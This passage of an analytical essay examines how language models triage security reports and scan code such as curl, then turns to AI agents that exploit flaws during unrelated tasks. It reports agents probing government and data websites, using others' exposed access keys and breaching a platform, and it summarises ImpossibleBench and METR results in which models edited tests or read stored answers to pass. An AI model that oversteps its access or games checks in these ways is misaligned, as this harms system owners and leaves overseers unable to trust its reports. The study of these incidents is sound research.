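Overall accuracy looks respectable mainly because most of the reports were valid. Accepting every report would have scored about 86 per cent, more than GPT-5 or DeepSeek did. GPT-5's rejections were unreliable, since programmes had accepted about two-thirds of the reports it rejected.

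Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing information. Some reports described a plausible flaw in an asset that the model could not know was outside the programme's scope. Others relied on screenshots or videos and contained too little text to judge. The human reviewers had this information, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would reason if they had it too. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better.

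In a second experiment, limited to reports about information disclosure, the researchers also gave GPT-5 past reports and the programme's asset table, which lists websites, apps and other assets as in or out of scope. For each new report, software retrieved up to three earlier ones of the same type with a very similar meaning. If a programme had rejected an earlier report, the prompt included the reason, taken from the researchers' taxonomy of rejections.

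| Information given to GPT-5 | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports recognised | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 87.2% | 29.3% | 78.1% |
| Report and asset table | 76.8% | 33.3% | 69.9% |
| Report and past reports with reasons | 89.1% | 85.6% | 88.5% |
| All of these | 79.1% | 86.3% | 80.3% |

With the asset table alone, GPT-5 recognised slightly more invalid reports but wrongly rejected many more valid ones. The researchers suggest that the entries, often just web addresses or ranges of network addresses, were too general to help. The tables also omit which attackers a product defends against and why a programme excludes a kind of finding. A written threat model can include this information, so the drop in accuracy is not evidence against giving one to a language model.

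### Overlap between the examples and the test

The past reports helped a great deal, but they may have made the test too easy. Zheng and colleagues do not report keeping the tested reports out of the collection of examples, and they appear to have tested more than the fifth they had set aside. A fifth of the 931 information-disclosure reports is about 186, of which roughly 29 would be invalid. The published rate of 29.3 per cent does not fit 29 reports, because 8 would be 27.6 per cent and 9 would be 31.0 per cent. It does fit 43 out of 147, and the published rates imply about 147 invalid reports in the whole category. If the researchers tested the whole category, they also tested the reports they had used to build the examples.

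They excluded duplicates during retrieval, which may have stopped the program from retrieving the same report it was being tested on. But they chose the similarity threshold to find reports about "essentially the same issue", so near copies could still appear. In their worked example, the tested report concerned a video that exposed a hacker's email address. It cited an earlier report about the same kind of exposure, and the program retrieved that earlier report.

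Retrieving similar cases is reasonable, since human reviewers also use precedents. But the experiment did not include a comparison with a method that simply copied the outcome of the closest past report, which might have done nearly as well. The result of 85.6 per cent is a better guide to performance on repeat reports than on by-design findings unlike any a programme has received. It also combines all reasons for rejection, so it doesn't measure how often GPT-5 recognised intended behaviour.

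### Scores in a queue of mostly invalid reports

In the HackerOne collection, 86 per cent of the reports were valid. Many real queues contain far fewer valid reports, and this changes what a model's acceptance is worth. Let p be the share of valid reports in the queue, r the share of valid reports that the model accepts, and s the share of invalid reports that it recognises. The share of accepted reports that are valid is then:

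pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose a queue has 1,000 reports, of which 250 are valid, and GPT-5 performs as it did in the first experiment. It accepts 91.2 per cent of the valid reports, or 228, and 72.5 per cent of the 750 invalid ones, or about 544. About 30 per cent of the 772 accepted reports are therefore valid. In the first experiment, 88.5 per cent of accepted reports were valid at the same error rates, because valid reports were more common.

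At the rates from the past-report experiment, GPT-5 would accept about 223 valid reports and 108 invalid ones, so about 67 per cent of accepted reports would be valid. This would save reviewers a lot of work, but the rates might not carry over to a real queue, which can contain crude fabrications that are easier to recognise than the rejected reports in the collection, or polished ones that are harder.

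The problem gets worse as valid reports become rarer. If only one report in 20 were valid, as Daniel Stenberg estimated for curl in early 2026, only about 6 per cent of accepted reports would be valid at the first experiment's rates. Each mistake also wastes a lot of time. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), assessing a report takes from hours to several days and usually involves several members of the security team.

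*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a 2025 conference talk by Dolan-Gavitt, uses a more extreme example, from medicine. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test for it is right 99 per cent of the time, both for people who have the disease and for people who don't. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that examines thousands of pieces of code, few of which contain a vulnerability.

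### What the labels measure

The HackerOne scores also depend on what the programmes meant by their decisions. The collection contains only reports that reporters and vendors chose to publish, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that private programmes may work differently. Its high share of valid reports suggests that it is not typical. By contrast, Stenberg said in September 2025 that only "a small fraction" of the almost 600 reports curl had received in more than six years were valid.

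Treating every rejection as "invalid" can also penalise correct answers. Zheng and colleagues count Not Applicable and Spam as invalid in their data description, but their instructions to the models add Informative, which can cover real flaws with little impact. The test marks a model wrong if it correctly recognises such a flaw and answers "valid". A model could therefore improve its score by learning what programmes decline to act on, without getting better at recognising false claims or intended behaviour.

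The researchers also found 259 pairs of reports that had the same type of weakness and a very similar meaning, but different closing states. In 155 pairs, or 60 per cent, the reporter with the higher reputation score got the better outcome. The reporter with the lower score did better in 66 pairs, and the two scores were equal in 38.

Reviewers may give well-known reporters the benefit of the doubt, as Zheng and colleagues suggest. But acceptance could also explain high reputations, because each accepted report adds seven points to the reporter's score. Reporters with high scores may also be better at choosing targets or demonstrating harm.

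Their main example, a pair of clickjacking reports, shows how hard it is to tell flaws from accepted behaviour. In clickjacking, a malicious page tricks visitors into clicking on a hidden copy of another site. A reporter with 8,342 points told Palo Alto Software about a flaw in its app, and the company fixed it. A reporter with 44 points sent Kubernetes a nearly identical proof of concept for its website. Kubernetes closed that report as Informative because the clicks could not change anything sensitive. Both decisions could be correct, but a model that saw only the similar wording would have little chance of predicting both.

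Among reports that RoBERTa had rejected, human reviewers had accepted 59 per cent of those from reporters with high reputations, but only 31 per cent of those from reporters with low ones. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as leniency towards trusted reporters. Yet the published rates imply that about 93 per cent of all high-reputation reports were valid, compared with 79 per cent of low-reputation reports. When more of a group's reports are valid, a larger share of a model's rejections will be mistakes. If RoBERTa had made errors at the same rates in both groups as it did in the low-reputation group, reviewers would have accepted about 60 per cent of the high-reputation reports it rejected. The difference in quality could therefore explain the whole gap. Reviewers may still be biased, but this comparison doesn't establish it.

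### Planted secret strings

XBOW builds agents that attack software to find its flaws. In a 2025 talk, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of XBOW argued that models could not yet be trusted to confirm their own findings, even when they could run commands. One agent made a quoting mistake, read the password file on its own machine and took this for a successful attack. XBOW therefore asks the agent for evidence and checks it with ordinary code.

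For many flaws, a secret string provides the evidence. A tester plants a long random string somewhere an attacker should not be able to reach, such as a file outside a website's public folder, a database, or a server on the internal network. The agent then attacks the application, and a program compares any string the agent returns with the planted one. A match proves that the agent reached the protected place, because it could hardly have guessed the string.

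This check removes most false claims, but somebody has to choose the protected place first. In the notation used earlier, planting a string in a file puts "read this file" in F, the set of things the policy forbids. Returning the string can prove that the agent is able to read the file, but not that the owner forbids it. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of web applications for home storage devices, many of which deliberately let users read any file on the server. An agent can therefore return a planted string by using a feature that works as designed.

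Default passwords raise a similar problem. XBOW tested applications from Docker Hub, a public collection of ready-made software packages, and advises changing the default passwords first. Otherwise, agents find many of the strings just by logging in as an administrator. Such a login might still point to an insecure default, but with the passwords changed, the test doesn't cover that question.

To find flaws in an application's own rules, a person has to plant the strings, for example in another user's private profile or an administrator-only area. XBOW used this method to find a way around the access controls in Redmine, a project management system. The person planting the strings needs to know who should be able to see each part of the application, and a scanner that looks only at code may lack this information.

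For flaws that leave no secret to retrieve, XBOW uses other checks, some of which agents have found ways to cheat. One check was supposed to confirm that an attacker could run a script on a target website. An agent passed it by supplying a link that contained its own script, which displayed the expected message without any flaw in the site. Requiring stricter evidence prevents some false alarms but can also exclude real flaws. For instance, a check that requires an agent to read any file it is given will miss a flaw that exposes only certain files.

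With this approach, XBOW reported 174 vulnerabilities from its Docker Hub tests and had a backlog of about 650 more. These results depended on people and filters to select sensible targets. Before the attacks, the team had a model judge whether each package looked like a mature web application and whether the planned attacks made sense under its threat model.

### A benchmark of false alarms

Agents that can search a codebase are much better at checking factual claims than models that answer after one look. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested agents on warnings from static analysers, which are programs that look for flaws without running the code. Its main test used the OWASP Benchmark, 2,740 small Java programs that are each known to be flawed or safe. At least one of four analysers raised a false alarm on 1,303 of the 1,325 safe programs, or 98.3 per cent. After SWE-agent,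 running on Claude Sonnet 4, reviewed the warnings, false alarms remained on 6.3 per cent. When the same model reviewed them without the agent's tools, false alarms remained on 23.0 per cent.

One of the safe programs stores a visitor's text under one name and a fixed, harmless value under another. It then retrieves the harmless value and uses it in a system command. The analysers warn that a visitor could control the command, but a careful reader can establish that this is false without knowing what the owner intended.

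A smaller test, with 50 warnings from real Java projects, has the same emphasis on facts. The researchers labelled nearly all the warnings by hand and counted one as a true vulnerability if it "accurately represented its description and category". Under this standard, a correct description of behaviour that the owner accepts could count as a vulnerability. The benchmark therefore measures how well agents recognise false claims, and a high score doesn't mean they can recognise by-design findings.

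Even for factual claims, the agents sometimes dismissed real flaws. Xiong and Zhang found that the best configuration wrongly dismissed the flaws in 314 of the 1,411 vulnerable OWASP programs, or about 22 per cent. On the real Java projects, GPT-5 with a different agent, OpenHands, recognised 93.3 per cent of the false alarms but dismissed about two-thirds of the real flaws.

In the OWASP test, the best configuration dismissed only 1.1 per cent of real SQL injections, in which an attacker's text becomes part of a database command, but 77.2 per cent of weak encryption flaws and 84.5 per cent of weak hashing flaws. An agent can find an injection by tracing data through the code. A hash is a short value computed from data, and a weak one may be harmless for detecting accidental changes to a file but dangerous for protecting passwords. The agent sometimes dismissed warnings about these flaws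 as mere advice about good practice.

Agents also made the opposite mistake, reporting some cookies as vulnerable only because an optional protection was missing, and some programs because they contained a weak cipher that never ran. Xiong and Zhang call this "overly conservative threat modeling". The benchmark assigns one correct answer to each small program but gives agents little information about what the program is for, so some errors in these categories may reflect a missing policy rather than a failure to understand the code.

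Reading the code step by step helped more than having more text. The researchers collected another 50 warnings from five C and C++ programs, choosing flaws fixed after Claude Sonnet 4's training data ended. SWE-agent recognised 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real problems. Without the agent's tools, the model recognised only eight false alarms, even when given all the files the agent had read. This is encouraging for factual checks, but it is less clear that a longer search would help with judging intent, because the code may contain no evidence of what the owner decided.

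### Scans of curl in 2026

Models have also improved at finding vulnerabilities. They found under 20 per cent of those in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The scans of curl test a different skill, because curl's maintainers have reviewed the findings and decided whether each one violates their policy.

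In May, curl's maintainers confirmed only one of the five vulnerabilities that Mythos reported. In the same analysis, Mythos also listed bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities. Stenberg counted about twenty well-explained bugs in all, with "barely any false positives". The model was therefore much better at describing curl's behaviour than at deciding which problems mattered for security.

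A larger scan that autumn gave a similar result. The new service in Anthropic's announcement, Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, sends findings to participating projects without human review. A curl maintainer signed the project up at the end of October, and on 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities. The scanner rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. It listed another 23 findings separately as ordinary bugs, so it had already tried to tell bugs from vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts on the 45:

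| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| "Just a bug" | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The scanner identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91 per cent), but the maintainers regarded only 5 of those 41 (about 12 per cent) as vulnerabilities. Almost all the disagreement was therefore about whether a real problem counted as a vulnerability. In the one completely wrong case, the scanner had the issue backwards, and its suggested patch would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

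Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Eighty per cent of them described bugs rather than vulnerabilities, compared with an average of about 43 per cent of the vulnerability reports sent to curl earlier in the year. Many of the scanner's findings were also problems that no user had run into.

Part of this difference comes from the maintainers. They had been gradually raising the requirements for a low-severity vulnerability, and now classified more of the unlikely problems as ordinary bugs. They might have confirmed some of the 36 under their earlier standard. The maintainers also set the policy and judged the findings themselves, so another project might have classified the same bugs differently. Still, other findings did meet curl's standard, and by mid-November Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl that year.

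People can also improve the results by reviewing findings before they submit them. Engineers at the security company Aisle spent about a year examining curl with AI tools, and their work led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or individual has found in curl (Stenberg, 2026, *A curl audit by Aisle*). Stenberg credits detailed and accurate findings "backed up by a team of skilled humans". Stenberg doesn't say how many reports Aisle submitted, so its success rate can't be compared with OSS Scanner's. Aisle also started earlier, when some of the flaws may have been easier to find.

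### What the policy file contributed

curl's disclosure policy contains much of the information that a scanner would need to classify its findings. The AI-assisted scan from May that demoted its own findings had read this file. It found a small memory leak, for example, and filed it as an ordinary bug because the policy excludes small leaks. The developer who ran the scan found less noise than in comparable scans of projects without a written policy.

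That is promising, but it is one person's impression, without published counts. The developer did not compare scans of curl with and without the file, and projects may differ in how much noise they produce for many reasons. The curl team did not publish a verdict on each demoted finding, so some demotions could have been wrong.

Stenberg's accounts of Mythos and OSS Scanner don't mention whether either scan used the policy. Loading that one file might have removed many of the disputed findings if the scanners had not read it. If they had, the results would suggest that a written policy is not enough. Curl's public documentation already covered three of the Mythos findings. Even a scanner that followed the list carefully could disagree with the maintainers if they had raised their standard without updating the list.

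The Apache Software Foundation's August scans also don't show whether a policy file removes the right findings, because the published comparison of scans with and without reviewed threat models was about cost. To find out, maintainers would have to judge the findings the agent dismissed as well as those it reported.

### When a "true positive" is not a vulnerability for its owner

Anthropic also runs a programme in which outside security firms review findings before maintainers receive them. It publishes a "true positive rate" for these findings, which *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as the share that the firms confirmed as real, "including duplicates and 'won't fix' findings". Anthropic says the "won't fix" findings include real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because they fall outside the project's threat model.

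In early November, the true positive rate was 94.2 per cent, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). This is close to the 91 per cent of OSS Scanner's curl findings that identified a real problem, and far above the 11 per cent that curl's maintainers accepted as vulnerabilities. The samples differ, since the curl findings came from one project and had no human review. But the comparison illustrates how a scanner can have a high true positive rate even if maintainers reclassify most of its reports.

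VulnCheck questions the rate because Anthropic had marked about 1,650 of its 37,966 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The duplicates don't lower the rate, because Anthropic's definition counts them as real. The withdrawn findings could include false claims, but they are only about 1 per cent of the total. The "won't fix" findings matter more for judging intent, because they count as successes even when the project's policy excludes them.

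Anthropic's definition is reasonable for measuring whether the models invent flaws, but it doesn't measure how many reports will need a security fix, which a maintainer may want to know. By October, Anthropic had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but had been able to review only about 6,000 by hand. OSS Scanner avoids the delay of manual review by sending unreviewed findings directly to the projects, whose maintainers must decide which ones violate their policies.

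## Agents that come upon a flaw while doing other work

An agent that comes upon a flaw while doing other work has to decide whether to use it, whereas an agent triaging a report only has to classify somebody else's finding. For instance, an agent that finds an open internal server while repairing a build usually has no threat model for that server and nobody checking its decision. The person who gave it the task may not own the server either, so that person's instructions may not settle whether the agent is allowed to log in. Review also comes too late to prevent a login, whereas a maintainer can still correct a wrong label on a report.

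Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, distinguishes two risks that agents pose. An attacker can take control of an agent, for instance by prompt injection, or the agent can itself act as the attacker. This section covers the second risk, where nobody has tampered with the agent and its task is legitimate.

A successful request is weak evidence of permission, because a vulnerability allows something that the system's policy forbids. How weak depends on why the agent made the request. Suppose system owners permit 950 of every 1,000 ordinary requests an agent makes, and their systems fail to block one forbidden request in ten. Of the 50 forbidden requests, 5 succeed, so the owners permit more than 99 per cent of the successful requests (950 of 955). Now suppose the agent meets a refusal and tries odd requests to get around it, and the owners permit only 50 in 1,000 of these.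 Then 95 forbidden requests succeed, and the owners permit only about a third of the successful requests (50 of 145). It is therefore reasonable for an agent that follows links and fills in search forms to assume that a successful request was permitted, but this is a poor assumption for an agent looking for a way around a refusal.

### Probes during routine data gathering

In September 2026, the non-profit research lab Transluce published evidence of agents behaving in this second way on real websites. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) studied the public records of a security service that scans web addresses. Agents had sent requests to other websites through the service, and its records preserved those requests. The researchers identified about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come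 from agents.

Most of the activity looked like attempts to find data for web-search questions. In three cases, after ordinary requests had failed, the agents sent inputs meant to exploit security flaws in the data provider's website. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) added two more cases in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, after searching the records of a Portuguese web archive.

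| Website | Dates in 2026 | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | Not directly linked |
| Data USA, a collection of public statistics | 28 May | Linked to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Not confidently attributed |
| US Department of Education's civil rights data | 17 June | Many requests carried a tag beginning with "oai" |
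| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Linked to the same group as Data USA |

The probes were a small part of the traffic. At Library and Archives Canada, they made up 13 of 899 requests, and the agents seem to have been searching for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. At the Department of Education, agents made more than 200,000 requests, and Cable and colleagues describe one rudimentary attempt among them. The requests there matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to reported victims of race-related harassment. Answering that question does not call for testing a website's security.

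All five attempts appear to have failed, but the evidence is incomplete because the agents may also have used private scans or other services that left no public record. Shared targets, tactics and timing link the Data USA and Australian institute cases to OpenAI. This is good circumstantial evidence, but OpenAI's own logs would be more conclusive.

The records also don't include the agents' reasoning. In the 40 seconds before the attempt at the Department of Education, the agents sent a series of unusual values for the state they were asking about. The researchers could not tell whether the agents were looking for a flaw or just trying to work out how an unfamiliar interface numbered the states. A website's owner would have the same difficulty, since a curious user and an attacker can begin with identical requests.

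The attempts failed, so they revealed no vulnerability in these websites and a triager would have nothing to classify. But the agents had still tried to get past the sites' controls without permission. They have some defence, since they wanted public statistics and, as far as Transluce could tell, obtained nothing that wasn't public. In the notation used earlier, reading those figures is not in F, but trying to break a site's filters can be, even if the agent wants only one harmless number, because a successful attempt may expose much more. Some of the wider activity that Cable and colleagues found on government sites also broke the sites' published rules of use.

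A more serious incident occurred in Australia in June, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around restrictions on a portal for Medicare statistics, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). The Australian government said that OpenAI's agents had reached non-public information and gained write access to file servers, and that OpenAI told it only on 10 September (Nolan (2026), *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*).

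An agent can also lack permission when no software is broken. Fortune (2026) reports researcher Kenneth DeGraff's finding that agents had collected access keys other people had left exposed online and used them to query an FBI site for crime statistics. The site worked as intended when it accepted a valid key, and its figures were meant for the public. But whoever left a key on an obscure code-sharing page had not given strangers permission to use it. An agent that checks only for vulnerabilities would find none here and might use the keys.

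### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not immediately comment on Transluce's first report. Two days after it appeared, the company said it was reviewing the findings, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was continuing to review how its agents used the internet "during training and evaluation". OpenAI said most of the activity it had examined so far was routine research, in which agents read public pages to answer questions. The Department of Education found no evidence that its website or databases had been affected.

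By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. It stressed that a notice didn't necessarily mean a security incident, and might only point out a design issue or a weakness the organisation would want to address. It also sent notices where it could not establish whether the information its agents reached was supposed to be public. The agents had faced that question in the middle of a task, and OpenAI sometimes couldn't answer it even with its own logs and weeks to investigate.

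OpenAI explained that some models had used internet access "in unintended ways" and that others had lacked ideal restrictions, according to a statement that Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) quotes from Reuters. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes its most serious incident, a July break-in at a platform for sharing AI models, to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Transluce's cases fit that description, although the break-in was a far larger matter.

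Training may have contributed. If a developer grades an agent only on whether it finds the right figure, the agent scores just as well when it gets the figure improperly. Cable and colleagues saw a gradual escalation between November and June, which they consider consistent with agents learning such behaviour over one or more training runs, but not proof of it.

A separate investigation by the security company Asymmetric Security suggests that the activity was widespread. It found that OpenAI's agents had accessed data, most of it public, from 55 websites between March and 20 September (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*). None of these investigations shows how often the agents tried this, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many data-gathering tasks they completed without trying it.

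### Whether models recognise an unintended route

Controlled experiments can measure how often agents exploit flaws and make the owner's intention explicit. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks from two established benchmarks, but alters the tests that check an agent's code so that they contradict the written task. One version changes a single expected answer, and another adds a test that contradicts an existing one. An agent that follows the written task must fail, so any agent that passes has taken a shortcut, which the researchers count as cheating.

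GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks with one changed answer in realistic software projects with many files, but on only 2.9 per cent of short, self-contained problems with the same kind of change. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that detected the tests and returned the expected output.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often agents cheated on the short problems with contradictory tests. Under the loosest instructions, which asked the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the agent could not do both. But GPT-5 and o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time when the researchers removed the demand to pass the tests. Under the strictest instructions, which told agents to stop and explain if a test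 was wrong, GPT-5 cheated 1 per cent of the time and o3 cheated 33 per cent of the time.

Stricter wording helped less on the realistic projects, where GPT-5 still cheated in 54 per cent of the tasks with contradictory tests. The researchers then let agents end a task by submitting a short message asking for human intervention. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9 per cent and o3's fell from 49 to 12 per cent, though the effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. So on many of these tasks, GPT-5 and o3 could notice a problem and leave it to a person, but often did so only if the set-up offered that as a way to finish.

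ImpossibleBench measures only what agents do. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closer to measuring what they understand. METR, which evaluates AI models, had found o3 exploiting flaws in the code that scored its work. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it found the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned that instead. After o3 planned one such exploit, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten.

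On some other tasks, o3 reliably judged that its shortcuts were what the user wanted, so METR's result doesn't mean that the model always knew when they were unwanted. The question may also have helped the model, since being asked whether a plan fits the user's intention is a hint that it might not. An agent gathering statistics gets no such hint unless its instructions include one. METR also thinks models may treat some of these tasks as games in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge.

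METR then added different instructions to one task and ran o3 20 times with each. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned a shortcut in most runs. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of wording in ImpossibleBench. The strictest ImpossibleBench instructions may have worked better because they told the agent what to do when it met a problem, while METR's were mostly prohibitions. But the tasks also differed, and even within ImpossibleBench o3 responded less to instructions than GPT-5 did, so the comparison doesn't establish the reason.

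Shortcuts were rare in most of METR's tests. In one large collection of tasks, METR detected them in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs, although it may have missed some. They were more than 43 times as common in another collection, perhaps because o3 could see the entire scoring code there. METR also had trouble deciding what to count as a shortcut. In many runs of one task, the agent tried to read stored answers that didn't exist. METR counted these attempts, but acknowledged that they may not be cheating. Transluce's cases are less doubtful, because the websites were real and belonged to somebody else.

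Both experiments used models from 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to those of current models, though the incidents of 2026 suggest that newer models still took unintended routes, at least during training and evaluation. In both experiments, the agent also had the owner's wishes in writing or could easily infer them from the task. A website's owner has usually told a visiting agent much less.

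### Intended functions and gates in US law

US courts have faced a similar question about people. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access certain computers "without authorization", or to go beyond the access one has. It doesn't define authorisation, so judges have had to decide what a computer's owner permits when the computer doesn't block access.

In United States v. Morris (1991), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who had released a self-spreading program onto the internet in November 1988. It exploited flaws in a mail program and in the finger user-lookup service. Morris argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access, because he had accounts on several of the connected computers and was entitled to use both services. The court disagreed because he had not used them "in any way related to their intended function".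 He had found holes in them that gave him a way into other computers, rather than using them to send mail or look up users.

Critics of this test object that a user often can't know what a function is intended for. Somebody has to specify the intended design, as with the intended machine in Dullien's theory, and in a criminal case a wrong guess can mean prison. In a later case, a jury convicted Andrew Auernheimer in 2012 over a program that collected about 114,000 email addresses of iPad owners from an AT&T server. The server had returned an address to anyone who sent it a valid device number. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong state, so it never had to decide whether returning the addresses was the server's intended function or a flaw.

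The Supreme Court took a different approach in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his valid login to look up a licence plate in exchange for money. His department's rules forbade this, but the court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access. It described a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" into whether a person can enter a system and the particular area within it. Van Buren was allowed into the database, so his improper purpose did not make the search a crime under this Act.

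The main weakness of this reading is that the court didn't say what counts as a gate. In a footnote, it left open whether only technical barriers count or whether contracts and policies do too. If only technical barriers count, a Ray cluster with no login has its gates up, even though its operator never meant strangers to run programs there. If policies also count, breaking a website's terms of use could become a crime, which is close to what the majority wanted to avoid.

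The two tests help an agent in different situations. Reading a public page raises little difficulty under either. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), another appeals court reasoned that a computer hosting public web pages has no gates to raise or lower. The reasoning in Morris counts against sending a data provider an input meant to defeat its filters, because that is hard to describe as using a search function for its intended purpose. And an exposed access key opens a gate for the key's owner, not for whoever finds it. But these cases concern people who acted deliberately, so they don't settle who is responsible when an agent chooses such a route by itself. The owner may also forbid conduct that isn't criminal.

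### Scope as permission

Owners can remove much of this uncertainty by giving permission in advance. A bug-bounty programme's scope, for example, lists the assets researchers may test and often limits the methods they may use. A programme may permit tests on a researcher's own accounts but forbid anything that slows the service down or accesses another customer's data.

Whether something is a flaw is a separate question from whether an agent may test it. Factlink lets researchers test only its staging site, so an agent that found a flaw there would not have permission to check whether the real service had it too. The agent could report the flaw and leave Factlink to check the real service.

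Sometimes the company had no authority to permit testing. A flaw in one of the third-party sites that Shopify excluded might expose Shopify's customers, but only that site's operator could allow testing. An agent that follows a link from an in-scope website can easily reach such a site without any visible sign that the owner has changed.

Purpose also matters, because a bounty permits researchers to look for flaws so that the company can fix them. Similarly, since May 2022, US Department of Justice policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning testing done to find or correct a flaw and designed to avoid harm. Transluce's agents were trying to answer questions about school counsellors and divorce records, so their probes would not fit that description. Even if the Department of Education had run a bounty covering its statistics site, the agents would have had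 permission to test for a flaw and report it, but not to use one to get their answers.
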